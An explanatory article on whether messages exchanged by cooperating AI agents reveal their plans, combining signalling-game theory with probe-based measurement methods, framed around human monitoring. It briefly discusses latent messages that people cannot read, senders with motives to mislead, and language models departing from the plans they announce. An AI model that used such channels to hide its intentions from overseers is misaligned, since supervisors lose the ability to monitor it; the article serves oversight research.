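# Whether messages between cooperating AI agents reveal their intentions, and how to test it

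## What it means for a message to reveal an intention

A multi-agent AI system is a set of programs, called agents, that observe the same environment and choose actions in it, often to complete a shared task. Examples include robots in a warehouse and language models that split a research job. Each agent usually sees only part of what is going on, so designers often let agents send each other messages.

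The study of such messages draws heavily on the philosopher David Lewis's signalling game, in which a speaker describes an object and a listener has to pick it out from several. Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 publications in *Emergent Language* and found that work surged between 2016 and 2018, when researchers turned to multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error to earn more reward.

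One practical reason to study whether messages reveal intentions is that a person who could read them might catch a fault or a bad plan before the agents acted. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) gives human monitoring as one reason to measure communication carefully. But a message can help the agents without revealing what its sender will do next, since it may only describe what the sender sees. To decide whether a message reveals an intention, we need an account of what an intention is in a program and a way to measure how much the message reveals about it.

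### Two agents and two goals

*Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh, 2025) uses about the simplest setting in which the problem comes up. Two agents move on a square grid with two goal cells. At each step, an agent stays put or moves one cell up, down, left or right. The team earns 1 point when the agents stand on different goals, loses 0.1 when they stand on the same one, and loses 0.01 for every step. In the harder version, an agent sees only its own position and the objects within a few cells of it, so one agent may know of a goal that the other can't see. Even when both see both goals, they may set off for the same one.

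Each agent learns a policy π(a | h, m), which gives the probability that it takes action a given its history of observations h and the message m that its teammate sent one step earlier.

In one of the two designs that Hill and colleagues compared, the message is a single bit, 0 or 1, and nobody assigns it a meaning. In this approach, called emergent communication, the agents develop a code during training because having one earns reward. The bit 0 might come to mean "I am targeting the first goal", and 1 the second. But in the version of the task where both agents see everything, the experimenters shuffled the order of the goals in one agent's input, so the first goal on one agent's list may not be the first on the other's. A workable code would therefore have to be based on something both agents can identify, such as which goal is nearer the top. An outside observer doesn't know in advance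 what that something is, or whether the bit concerns goals at all.

Other agents send a vector, a list of numbers, which can carry more information than a bit but is harder to decode. Agents built on language models can also write text ("I'll take the upper goal") or send a latent message, which consists of some of the model's internal numbers. A latent message is usually a hidden state, which *Beyond tokens* (2026) defines as the output of one complete block of the model for one token (a word or piece of a word). Some systems instead send the key-value cache, a store of numbers that the model keeps for reuse while it generates text. According to *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), text works between any two models, but the sender has to generate it and may leave out useful details, while a latent message makes the sender's internal state directly usable by the receiver. That may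 help the receiving agent, but it is mostly a disadvantage for a person following the exchange, who can't read a few thousand numbers the way they can read a sentence.

The other design on the grid is a plan-carrying message. The sender encodes its current observation and the last message it received as an internal state. It draws an action from its policy, uses a small learned model to predict the next internal state, draws another action from there, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps. A second network then compresses the predicted path into a short string of symbols. An observer knows that the message describes this path, because the designers chose its content, but the meaning of each symbol is still learned in training. The path is a forecast of what the policy would do, and the sender is not bound to follow it, because it draws a new action at the next step.

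### Action, plan or outcome

Whether a forecast of that kind is an intention depends on the sense of the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) lists three: intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and intentional action. Philosophers disagree about how the three are related. For reading messages, it matters more that one can be present without the others, because a test for one is easily mistaken for a test for another.

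On the narrowest reading, an intention is the action the sender is about to take. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) counts an action as intended if the agent had at least one alternative and expected none of the alternatives to turn out better. An agent with only one possible move therefore doesn't intend it, even though any observer could predict it with certainty.

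On a wider reading, an intention includes the whole plan. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, argued that intentions are not reducible to desires plus beliefs, because people settle in advance on plans that coordinate their later actions with each other and with other people's. Sometimes they settle on one of several equally attractive options. In the grid, an agent halfway between the two goals likewise has equal reason to go to either, so an observer who knew the map and the reward rule perfectly would still need to know the agent's intention to predict which it would pick. Bratman also pointed out that intentions have to be consistent with each other in a way desires don't. Someone can want to play basketball and to finish a paper today, even knowing there is time for only one, but can't sensibly intend to do both.

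Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, turned this picture into a logic for artificial agents. They define commitment by the conditions under which an agent may give up a goal. They say an agent has a "persistent goal" if it wants something to become true, believes that it isn't true yet, and will not drop the goal until it believes that it has succeeded or that success is impossible. An agent intends an action if it has a persistent goal of having knowingly done it.

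The theory implies that if an agent moves right twice in a row, the second move can't be intentional, because an agent can't have the goal of having done what it has just done. This odd result matters for anyone who wants to infer intentions from single steps. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) fixes the problem by attaching an expected result to every intended action. A lumberjack's second stroke, for example, differs from the first because it should cut deeper. The message "I will move right" therefore reveals only part of an intention, since it gives the action but not the expected result.

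It is doubtful that trained agents have commitments in this sense. The policy on the grid receives the last four observations and, in the designs with messages, the teammate's latest message. It has no separate place to store a decision. Such an agent may still look committed, because each step towards a goal brings that goal closer and so makes it the better choice at the next step. Engineers also use the word "intention" more loosely than philosophers do. In *IntNet* (2026), a system for cooperative driving, the "intentions" that vehicles exchange are predictions of what each vehicle will observe over the next several time steps.

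The remaining reading concerns the outcome the sender is after. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define it causally: an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would have made the other action just as good. Their example is Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If the money were coming anyway, Bob would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If the car were doomed anyway, he would still light the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car. For an agent that follows policy π, the central condition is

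E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y held at the value π would have given it],

where U is the agent's utility, π′ is an alternative policy and Y is a set of outcomes. Y must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller set of outcomes would satisfy the condition. This requirement keeps side effects out. It lets means in, so a robot that fetches coffee also intends to get the beans.

Utilities and beliefs are hard to inspect in a trained network, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of the definition, in which an agent intended an outcome if it acts differently once an intervention guarantees that outcome. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent acts optimally under every such intervention and changes its policy only when it strictly gains. Real systems meet those conditions at best approximately, and the test can give wrong answers. GPT-4 translated a French text with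 instructions for making an explosive, then refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to know how to make the explosive. A likelier explanation is that the extra sentence changed more about the request than what the user knew.

### The same move for different reasons

CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to collect a coin, shows how an action can leave the intended outcome unclear. By default, the character starts at the far left and the coin sits at the far right. An agent trained on such levels runs right, but it could be trying to reach either the coin or the end of the level.

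Suppose the agent sent a teammate the message "moving right" before each step. The message would be accurate, and an observer could predict the next action from it almost perfectly. But the agent would send the same message whether it was pursuing the coin or the end of the level, so the observer could not tell which it was pursuing, however many recordings they collected. Moving the coin separates the two goals. When experimenters placed the coin directly in front of the agent, the agent carried on to the end of the level as before. A second agent, trained on levels with the coin in many different places, changed course to collect it. By the behavioural test, only the second agent intended to get the coin. Ward and colleagues are cautious about the first agent, because the experiment rules out the coin only as a sufficient reason for its behaviour, and they did not check every combination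 of outcomes that included the coin.

### Signalling and listening, in numbers

Lowe and colleagues define communication separately for the sender and the receiver. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages over an episode are statistically dependent on its observations or on its actions. A sender that only reports where the goals are therefore meets the definition without disclosing anything about its plans. An agent shows positive listening if some message makes it behave differently from how it would have behaved, given the same observation, had the message been all zeros. These definitions are very loose, as Lowe and colleagues acknowledge, and most agents with a channel will satisfy them to some degree, so it is more useful to ask how strongly an agent signals or listens than whether it does.

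For signalling, the standard measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For messages m and actions a it is

I(M; A) = Σ p(m, a) log₂ [ p(m, a) / ( p(m) p(a) ) ],

with the sum running over every pair of message and action. Base-2 logarithms give the answer in bits, natural logarithms in nats. Take a sender that goes left half the time and right half the time, and sends 0 and 1 equally often. Call it a match when 0 precedes a left move or 1 precedes a right move.

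| How often message and move match | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit |
| 80% | 0.28 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 0% | 1 bit |

In the 80% case, the pairs (0, left) and (1, right) each have probability 0.4, and the two mismatched pairs each have probability 0.1. If messages and moves were unrelated, every pair would have probability 0.25. The sum is therefore 2 × 0.4 × log₂(1.6) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.4), or about 0.28 bits. An observer who guesses from the message is right 80% of the time, but the message removes only a little more than a quarter of the uncertainty about the move. As the bottom row shows, mutual information does not depend on what a message is supposed to mean, so a sender that always announces the opposite of what it does is still perfectly informative to anyone who has worked out the habit.

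The result also depends on which quantity the message is compared with. Suppose both goals are to the sender's right, one high and one low, so that it starts by moving right in either case. A one-bit message that always identifies the chosen goal then carries 1 bit of information about the outcome and none about the next action. It would score zero on speaker consistency, a common measure that relates messages only to the sender's next action.

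Listening is harder to establish from records. Hill and colleagues found that, when both agents could see the whole grid, one of them moved up 13.5% of the time after receiving a 0 and 4.5% of the time after receiving a 1. They interpret this as influence, which may be right, but a layout that prompts the sender to send a 0 could also prompt the receiver to move up, even if the receiver ignores the message. Separating the two explanations requires changing the message while keeping the layout the same.

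### Four questions to put to a message

"Does the message reveal the sender's intention?" is really several questions, and each calls for a different kind of test.

1. Does the message encode the plan? Information about the sender's later moves or its goal has to be in the message in some recoverable form. A typical test trains a probe, a small separate model, to predict the plan from the message. Success shows that the information is there. It doesn't show that a person could read it or that the other agent does.

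2. Does the message predict the sender's actions better than what the reader already knows? If the sender always heads for the nearer goal, its message may carry a full bit about its next move, and a supervisor who can see the whole grid learns nothing from it. A teammate with a narrow field of view may learn a lot. The right quantity here is the mutual information that remains once the reader's other knowledge is taken as given, and it has no single value, because readers differ in what they know. A message has the most to add in Bratman's case, where the options are equally good and the situation leaves the choice open.

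3. Does the receiver use the message? Lowe and colleagues trained agents whose messages predicted their actions while their partners almost entirely ignored them. The reverse can happen too: a receiver may rely heavily on a message that reports only the position of a goal and contains nothing about the sender's plans.

4. Does the sender keep to the plan when circumstances change? Agreement between message and action in ordinary runs can't settle this, for the same reason that watching CoinRun with the coin in its usual place couldn't settle what the agent was after. A tester has to disturb something after the message has gone out, and then decide which departures count against the sender. By Cohen and Levesque's standard, an agent that announces the upper goal and turns back because its teammate is already standing there has broken no commitment, since the team can no longer succeed that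 way. An agent that turns back because the lower goal has become one step closer has.

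## What theory says a sender will reveal

Philosophers and economists developed a theory of signalling with people in mind. It identifies which habits of sending and responding are stable and when a sender has a motive to mislead, but it can't predict what a particular network will learn to send.

### Meaning by convention

In the smallest version of Lewis's signalling game, the world is in one of two equally likely states, and only the sender sees which. The sender sends 0 or 1, the receiver picks one of two acts, and both score a point if the act suits the state. If the sender uses a different signal for each state and the receiver picks the act that suits the state signalled, they score every time. Lewis called this a signalling system. The game has two of them, since either signal can stand for either state. A game with four states, four signals and four acts has 24.

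All of these systems work equally well, so the meaning of a signal is a convention. "Big" could have meant "small" and we wouldn't care, as the foreword to Lewis's *Convention* (1969) points out. The players don't have to agree on a code beforehand, and agents that develop one in training don't. Bertrand Russell doubted that a "parliament of hitherto speechless elders" ever met to decide what to call a cow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Lewis took this kind of worry as a reason to build a theory that needs no agreement.

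Outcomes other than a signalling system can also be stable. Suppose the sender always sends 0 and the receiver always picks the same act, whatever the signal. They score half the time. The receiver can't improve on this alone, because a constant signal carries no information about the state, and the sender can't either, because the receiver ignores the signal. In game theory, this is an equilibrium, a situation in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. With three states, A, B and C, a stable outcome can also be partly informative. The sender might use one signal for both A and B and another for C. The receiver then always gets C right but has to guess between A and B, and scores two times in three on average.

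### When messages cost nothing

Lewis's players want the same thing. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked what happens when they don't quite. In their model the sender knows a number, the receiver takes an action that affects them both, and messages are free. They found that in equilibrium the sender divides the range of possible numbers into intervals and in effect reports only which interval the true number is in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and repaired it; the theorem stands.)

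A sender can sometimes be honest about a range even when it would lie about the exact number. Suppose the sender sees a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to match the number, while the sender wants the receiver to overshoot it by 0.1. Exact reports wouldn't stay honest, because the sender would inflate them and the receiver would learn to discount them. But if the only messages are "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", the receiver responds with the midpoints, 0.15 and 0.65. A sender whose number is exactly 0.3 would like a response of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it has no preference. Senders with lower numbers prefer 0.15 and senders with higher numbers prefer 0.65, so all of them tell the truth. If the sender wanted an overshoot of 0.25 or more, no division of the range would keep it honest, and the receiver would have no reason to believe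 any message.

Closer interests therefore make more informative messages possible, but don't guarantee them. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) give the example of Sally, a job applicant whose ability is high or low with equal probability. She and the firm both want her in the job that suits her, so she has no reason to lie. She could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, as long as the firm understood. But there is also an equilibrium in which Sally talks at random and the firm ignores her and always offers the undemanding job, which has the higher expected value for the firm when it has no information (1.5 points against 0.5). Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, and Farrell and Rabin point out that one always exists, however well the players' interests match.

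They also think it absurd as a prediction about people who share a language, because people start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask whether the speaker has a reason to lie. The same objection applies to language models that write to each other in English. It is much weaker for agents that begin training with symbols that have no usual meaning. Early in training, the sender's symbols are close to random, so the receiver gains little by attending to them, and the sender in turn gains little by making them informative.

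### When to believe a stated plan

Sally reports a fact about herself, but a sender who announces a plan can still change it, and the message may give the sender a reason to keep or drop the plan. Farrell and Rabin therefore set two conditions. A message is self-committing if the sender wants to carry out the announced plan once the receiver believes the message. A message is self-signalling if the sender wants the receiver to believe the message only when it is true.

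The message "I'll take the upper goal" meets both conditions on the grid. If the teammate believes it, the teammate will head for the lower goal, and the sender then does best by going to the upper one, which earns 1 point instead of −0.1. A sender heading for the lower goal would not want its teammate to believe the message, because the two would collide there. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by slacking no matter what the other does, a promise to work hard meets neither condition.

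In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann described a case that meets only one. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each choose whether to hunt stag or rabbits. Catching a stag takes both hunters, and rabbits are easier to catch when the other hunter isn't after them too. Each cell lists Artemis's payoff first, then Calliope's.

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
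|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Suppose Artemis says "I'll hunt stag". If she expects Calliope to believe her and hunt stag too, she gets 9 from hunting stag and 8 from hunting rabbits, so the message is self-committing. But if she has already decided to hunt rabbits, she gets 8 if Calliope hunts stag and only 7 if Calliope hunts rabbits. She therefore still wants Calliope to believe that she is hunting stag, so the message is not self-signalling. Aumann argued that since Artemis would send the message either way, it shows only what she wants Calliope to do, not what she will do herself. The mutual information between her message and her action would be zero.

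Calliope also has a lot to lose. If Artemis hunts stag with probability p, Calliope expects 9p from stag and 8p + 7(1 − p) from rabbits, so stag is worth the risk only if p is at least 7/8. Farrell and Rabin acknowledged that the argument was strong but suspected that talk would lead both hunters to choose stag anyway. Farrell had earlier suggested that the outcome depends on whether the sender chooses an action before or after sending the message.

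### How people behaved

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, tested this in Manchester with games in which both players simultaneously announced their intended choices by computer. One game had the same payoff structure as Aumann's. In another, a player who meant to play safe got the same payoff whatever the other did, so had no motive to mislead. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, ran similar games in Barcelona in which only one player sent a message, on paper. The table shows how often senders who announced the cooperative choice then made it.

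| Experiment | Announcements kept |
|---|---|
| Manchester, no motive to mislead | 87% |
| Manchester, Aumann-type payoffs | 45% |
| Barcelona, same Aumann-type payoffs as in Manchester | 89% |
| Barcelona, stag hunts, message before action | 94% |
| Barcelona, stag hunt, action before message | 57% |
| Barcelona, prisoner's dilemma | 10% |

The Manchester results support Aumann, since a modest change in payoffs roughly halved the rate at which people kept their word. But with the same payoffs, the rate in Barcelona was 89%. Charness suggested that simultaneous announcements may be harder to interpret, that people may trust paper more than a screen, or that the two groups had different expectations of each other, but left the question open. The prisoner's dilemma result rules out the explanation that the Barcelona players simply felt bound by what they had written. Aumann's condition seems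 to identify announcements whose reliability depends on the setting, but that doesn't make them worthless.

Charness's counts also show that a reliable message can be uninformative. When the message came first, 296 of the 315 senders who announced stag hunted it, but nearly everyone announced stag and nearly everyone hunted it, so the mutual information between announcement and action works out at only 0.09 bits. When the action came first, only 84 of the 147 senders who announced stag had chosen it, but 32 of the 33 who announced rabbits had chosen rabbits. The mutual information is still small in this condition, but it is higher, at 0.16 bits, even though Aumann's argument should be strongest here.

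The order of events also matters because a sender who speaks before acting may settle on a plan partly because of having announced it. The message then predicts the action well without revealing an earlier intention. If the sender has already acted, there is a settled intention for the message to reveal or hide. Announcements may have a similar effect on language models. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) found that exchanging non-binding messages cut the rate at which four small models switched actions between rounds from 63.8% to 18.9%. However, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that models often depart from announcements assigned to them.

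### What a shared reward changes

Cooperating agents often receive a single reward for the whole team. If each hunter receives the sum of the two payoffs, each gets 18 when both hunt stag, 14 when both hunt rabbits, and 8 when they split up. If Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she now wants Calliope to know it rather than to be misled, because 14 is better than 8. The same reasoning works for any common reward. Whatever the sender is about to do, the receiver's best response is also best for the sender, so a sender can't gain by misleading a receiver that responds well to the truth. This assumes that the agents pursue the reward they were trained on, which they may not, as the CoinRun agent showed.

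A sender with no reason to mislead may still have no reason to inform. If both agents can see the whole grid and each is much closer to a different goal, the layout already determines who goes where, and a message about it adds nothing. Because the receiver would learn nothing useful from the message, it has no incentive to start using it. This is one way a message could predict its sender's actions while the receiver ignores it, as happened with Lowe and colleagues' agents.

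A fixed habit can also replace a message. If one agent always takes the upper goal and the other always takes the lower, they never compete for the same one. The habit may make their routes longer, but four extra steps lower the team's score by only 0.04 points, while standing on the same goal instead of different ones lowers it by 1.1. A code that saved those four steps would raise the score very little, so training provides little incentive to develop one.

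Farrell and Rabin think economists overestimate the importance of such habits, because people can usually do better by talking. In their example, two colleagues who want to dine together could meet by habit at the poor restaurant by the station, for 1 point each, or name a good one and get 3 each. But they concede that talk can fail when both people speak at once and announce conflicting plans, like pedestrians who keep stepping aside in the same direction. A rigid convention may then work better. Agents that send messages simultaneously can get stuck in the same way, with both announcing the upper goal.

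Messages are more useful when each agent sees only part of the grid, since an agent can't work out from habit where an unseen goal is. But the receiver may then need to know the goal's position rather than the sender's plan.

### How much a message can hold

Even a sender with every reason to be open can fit only so much into a message. Let P be the plan and M a message with k possible values, and write H for entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. Then

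I(M; P) = H(M) − H(M | P) ≤ H(M) ≤ log₂ k.

The first inequality holds because the uncertainty H(M | P) can't be negative. The second holds because a quantity with k possible values has its maximum entropy, log₂ k, when all of them are equally likely. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals H(P) − H(P | M). Therefore H(P | M), the uncertainty about the plan that remains after reading the message, is at least H(P) − log₂ k.

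A three-step plan on the grid, with five possible actions at each step, can take 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 forms. If all 125 plans are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ 125, or about 6.97 bits. A one-bit message leaves at least 5.97 bits of uncertainty and raises an observer's chance of guessing the whole plan from 1 in 125 to at most 2 in 125. Naming any plan exactly would take 7 bits, which allow 128 possible messages.

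Real plans are rarely so evenly spread. If the layout leaves only two sensible routes, one to each goal, a single bit can identify the plan. The limit hardly matters for agents that send vectors, because a list of 64 numbers stored at 16 bits each can carry up to 1,024 bits, far more than any short plan needs. A babbling sender with the same channel would still convey nothing.

The limit is also an average over messages, so a particular message can exceed it. Suppose a sender transmits 1 when it is about to follow one specific plan out of the 125, and 0 otherwise. The average information is about 0.07 bits per message, but a 1 removes all 6.97 bits of uncertainty about the plan. If a supervisor wants to prevent that plan, the 1 is enough to identify it.

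## Predicting actions from recorded messages

Channel capacity limits how much a message can reveal. The simplest way to measure how much a particular agent's messages do reveal is to record them and test how well they predict the agent's later actions. This doesn't require changing the agents and can use existing logs. It can show whether the messages contain information about those actions, and whether they add anything to what a reader already knows.

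### From a log to a score

1. Record the sender's observation, its message and its later actions at every step, along with the episode and the identity of both agents. Silence belongs in the log too. Weil, Ekinci and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels*, let agents choose a message size at each step, where size zero means sending nothing, and the channel can lose messages. The size alone may predict an action, and a message that the sender sent may never have arrived.

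2. Split the data by episode. An agent walking towards the upper goal may send nearly the same vector ten times in a row. If some of those steps are in the training data and others in the test data, a probe can score well by recognising the episode.

3. Choose what to predict: the next action, the action three or ten steps later, or the goal the sender finally reaches. When both goals lie in the same direction, only the later targets can show that a message identifies the chosen one.

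4. Train four probes for each target. One sees only the message, one only the observation, and one both. The fourth sees the observation together with a message from another episode, which shows whether the extra input changes the score regardless of its content. It needs its own training on the shuffled messages. Swapping messages only at test time would show how heavily an existing probe relies on them, and a probe can rely on a message that merely repeats the observation.

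5. Score the probes on the held-out episodes. Besides accuracy, the tester should compute the log loss, which is the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability that the probe gave to the action the sender actually took.

The log loss converts directly into information. If L(M) is the loss of the probe that sees only messages, then

I(M; A) ≥ H(A) − L(M),

because no probe can, on average, do better than the uncertainty that really remains after reading the message. With five equally likely moves, H(A) is 2.32 bits, so a loss of 1.5 bits means that the messages carry at least 0.82 bits about the move. A poor probe gives a low figure, so failure to predict is weak evidence that the information is missing. (With a finite test set, all of these figures also have sampling error.)

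Designers can also train agents to do well on this kind of test. *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a network to predict the sender's actions from its messages, and maximises the mutual information between messages and actions. A high probe score for such agents mainly confirms that the training worked. It doesn't show that the messages add information beyond the observation, since the objective rewards any message that predicts the action.

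### Speaker consistency and context independence

When agents use only a few symbols, a tester can skip the probe and count how often each message goes with each action. Speaker consistency is the mutual information computed from those counts. For the action k steps after the message, it is

SC(k) = Σ p(mₜ, aₜ₊ₖ) log₂ [ p(mₜ, aₜ₊ₖ) / ( p(mₜ) p(aₜ₊ₖ) ) ].

Lowe and colleagues warn that the usual version of this test, which covers only the sender's next action, can miss messages about later events and messages whose meaning is spread over several steps.

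In games with randomly drawn payoffs, each agent sent a symbol and then chose an action. Speaker consistency, which measures the link between an agent's messages and its own actions, was 0.187 nats with two actions, 0.476 with four and 0.541 with eight. If the agents used all their actions equally often, these values would be about a quarter to a third of the maximum. However, the agents' partners almost entirely ignored the messages, and the link was a by-product of how the networks were built.

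Papers don't all mean the same thing by the term. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) has a normalised version, which for each agent is

½ [ Σₘ (1 − H(A | M = m) / Hₘₐₓ) + Σₐ (1 − H(M | A = a) / Hₘₐₓ) ],

where Hₘₐₓ is the largest entropy possible for the actions or the symbols. This rewards a one-to-one match between messages and actions, so an agent with two symbols for the same move loses points. It also gives every symbol equal weight, however rarely the agent sends it. A symbol that appears once in the log gets full marks in the first sum, since only one action ever followed it. In *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), speaker consistency is the similarity between messages about the same type of event, such as the first sight of a prey animal. An agent could score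 highly on that without its messages revealing anything about where it will go.

Context independence measures how closely single symbols correspond to single concepts:

CI = (1/|C|) Σ_c p(m_c | c) · p(c | m_c).

Here C is the set of concepts and m_c is the message that most strongly indicates concept c. Suppose a sender uses symbols 0 and 1 equally often for the upper goal, and 2 and 3 equally often for the lower. Each symbol identifies the goal with certainty, so the messages carry 1 bit about it. But context independence is 0.5, because the sender uses the best symbol for each goal only half the time. The experimenter also has to supply the concepts. If these are objects that the sender sees, a perfect score shows that the sender describes them consistently. To learn about intentions, the experimenter would have to use the sender's chosen goals as the concepts.

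### What a message adds to the observation

None of these scores separates a message about the sender's choice from a message about its surroundings. The stricter measure is conditional mutual information:

I(M; A | O) = Σ p(o, m, a) log₂ [ p(m, a | o) / ( p(m | o) p(a | o) ) ] = H(A | O) − H(A | O, M).

A message adds information about the action to the extent that it reduces the uncertainty left after the sender's observation is known. This can be estimated by training one probe to predict the action from the observation alone and another to predict it from both the observation and the message, then subtracting the second probe's loss from the first's.

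Three hypothetical senders each transmit one bit and then go left or right. The first sees a single goal, equally likely to be on either side. It sends 0 for left and 1 for right, then walks to the goal. The second sees two equally good goals, one on each side, picks one at random and sends its choice using the same code. The third also picks at random between two such goals, but its bit gives the chosen goal's position, first or second, on its own list, which is randomly reordered each episode.

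| What the bit conveys | Speaker consistency | Information added to the observation |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the only goal | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Side of the chosen goal | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| List position of the chosen goal | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The first sender's action follows from what it sees, so someone who sees the same thing learns nothing more about the action from the bit. The second sender's observation leaves both actions open, and the bit shows which one it will take. In the third case, anyone who can see the list can predict the action exactly from the message, but the messages look meaningless without it because a 0 precedes left and right moves equally often. The conditional measure can therefore be higher or lower than speaker consistency. A sender that faced the first situation in half its episodes and the second in the other half would have a speaker consistency of 1 bit, but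 its messages would add only 0.5 bits of information about its actions beyond what it observed.

The second result depends on the choice being random. If the network always chose left when the options were tied, a probe trained on observations would learn this pattern and the message would add nothing. More generally, a message adds information only if the sender's action depends on something outside O, such as a random draw, a memory of earlier steps or a message from its teammate. O should therefore normally include only what an observer could know about the situation. If it also included the sender's memory and the output of its random number generator, a message could add hardly anything, even if it stated the plan exactly.

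Lowe and colleagues trained probes to predict an agent's action from the payoffs, with and without its message. Leaving out the message did not significantly reduce accuracy, so the information in the messages was largely redundant. In *HumanCOIN*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly ask whether a person's intention carries information about the action beyond what the scene already gives. They recorded people's gaze, muscle activity and brain signals while they handled objects, and treat these signals as imperfect stand-ins for intention.

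### A baseline for each reader

The sender's observation, O, is the right baseline only for a reader who can see it. For any other reader, the baseline should be R, whatever that reader can see, and the quantity to measure is I(M; A | R). For a supervisor with a camera over the whole grid, the baseline probe should get the whole grid as input, and for a teammate, it should get the teammate's narrow view. An auditor who has only the message log should compare the message probe with a guess based on how often the sender takes each action.

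The auditor gets a full bit from each message of the first sender in the table. This can be valuable for monitoring, but the auditor learns only where the goal was. To infer the move, the auditor has to assume that the sender walks towards goals.

*Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (2025) describes a reader who sees one agent's messages and the other's moves, but not their goal. The speaker sees the goal's location on a grid and sends four bits to the listener, who has to walk there. If the listener goes right, right and up, and both agents are acting optimally, the goal has to be in one of the two rightmost columns and one of the top three rows. The moves alone narrow the goal to six cells, so a fair baseline for this reader would include them. Otherwise the test would credit the message with information that the reader could have inferred from the moves.

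### Predators and prey

*Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) applied the basic version of the test. Four predators chased four prey on a seven-by-seven grid. A capture required at least two predators and earned 10 points, and the team lost 0.5 points when a predator tried alone. Each predator could see prey within two cells but could not see the other predators, so coordination depended on messages.

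The researchers compared three message formats. A one-hot message of width b has a single 1 among b positions, so it has b possible values. A bit string of the same width has 2ᵇ possible values, and a continuous message is a list of b real numbers. They then trained a probe with one hidden layer of 128 units to predict each predator's action from the message it had sent. The probe was generally most accurate with continuous messages and least accurate with one-hot messages. It was much less accurate with short bit strings than with continuous messages, but the gap narrowed as the strings got longer, and at 32 bits it was slightly more accurate with bit strings.

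This ranking partly reflects how much information each format can carry. At width 32, a one-hot message can carry 5 bits and a bit string can carry 32. The agents' design also affects the ranking. Each predator computes a list of scores from its observation and feeds that list into its own action policy. In the continuous format, the predator sends this same list as its message, so the probe receives one of the inputs the predator used to choose its action. The one-hot format keeps only the position of the highest score.

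Each predator's message is a fixed function of its current observation. The network computes the scores from that observation alone and converts them to symbols without any random draw. The observation O therefore determines the message M, so I(M; A | O) is exactly zero for all three formats, however accurate the probe. Li and colleagues reported no probe trained on observations or on shuffled messages, which would have been the natural way to check this. Their result shows that a reader who can't see what a predator sees could predict its moves from its messages, but it doesn't show that the messages contained a decision that the observation didn't already determine.

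### Numbers between language models

Work from 2026 has applied similar tools to language models, mostly to predict something other than actions or plans. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) define a measure of how much a latent message contains about its sender, but they try to recover whether the sender's own answer to a problem was correct, which a supervisor might well want to know.

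Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Start Talking*, had pairs of agents play four games. In one condition, each agent could send only ten numbers of up to three digits, with no assigned meaning. Their statistical test concerns the receiver's action. But they also published exchanges along with what each sender did next, and these are good cases for testing the measures above.

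In one game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and each would rather the other did the shovelling. Each agent gets 3 points if both cooperate, and an agent that leaves the work to the other gets 5. One agent's prompt described it as cooperative and the other's described it as selfish. In the most common exchange between two copies of GPT-4o, the cooperative agent sent ten 3s and then cooperated, while the selfish agent sent ten 5s and then did not. When both agents' messages are pooled, the numbers in this exchange predict the action perfectly. But a reader who already knew which agent had which prompt would learn nothing more from them. Pooling different senders can therefore create speaker consistency even if no individual sender varies its messages.

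In the stag hunt, the most common exchange, which occurred in 18 of 50 runs, was a row of 4s from the cooperative agent and mostly 3s from the selfish one. The cooperative agent then cooperated in nine of those runs and defected in the other nine, so the exchange removed none of the one bit of uncertainty about its action.

### When the probe solves the task itself

A probe is a trained network, and a large one may learn more than how to read messages. For example, it may memorise its training data. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in probes that look for grammatical information inside language models. Their control task gives every word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only predict them by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on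 the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

For messages, the tester can assign a random action to each distinct symbol or string and keep that assignment throughout the data. If the probe learns these random pairings almost as well as the real ones, its accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence that the code has structure. This check is of little use when there are only two or four symbols, because any probe can memorise so few pairings and there is little structure to find. It is more useful for long strings and vectors.

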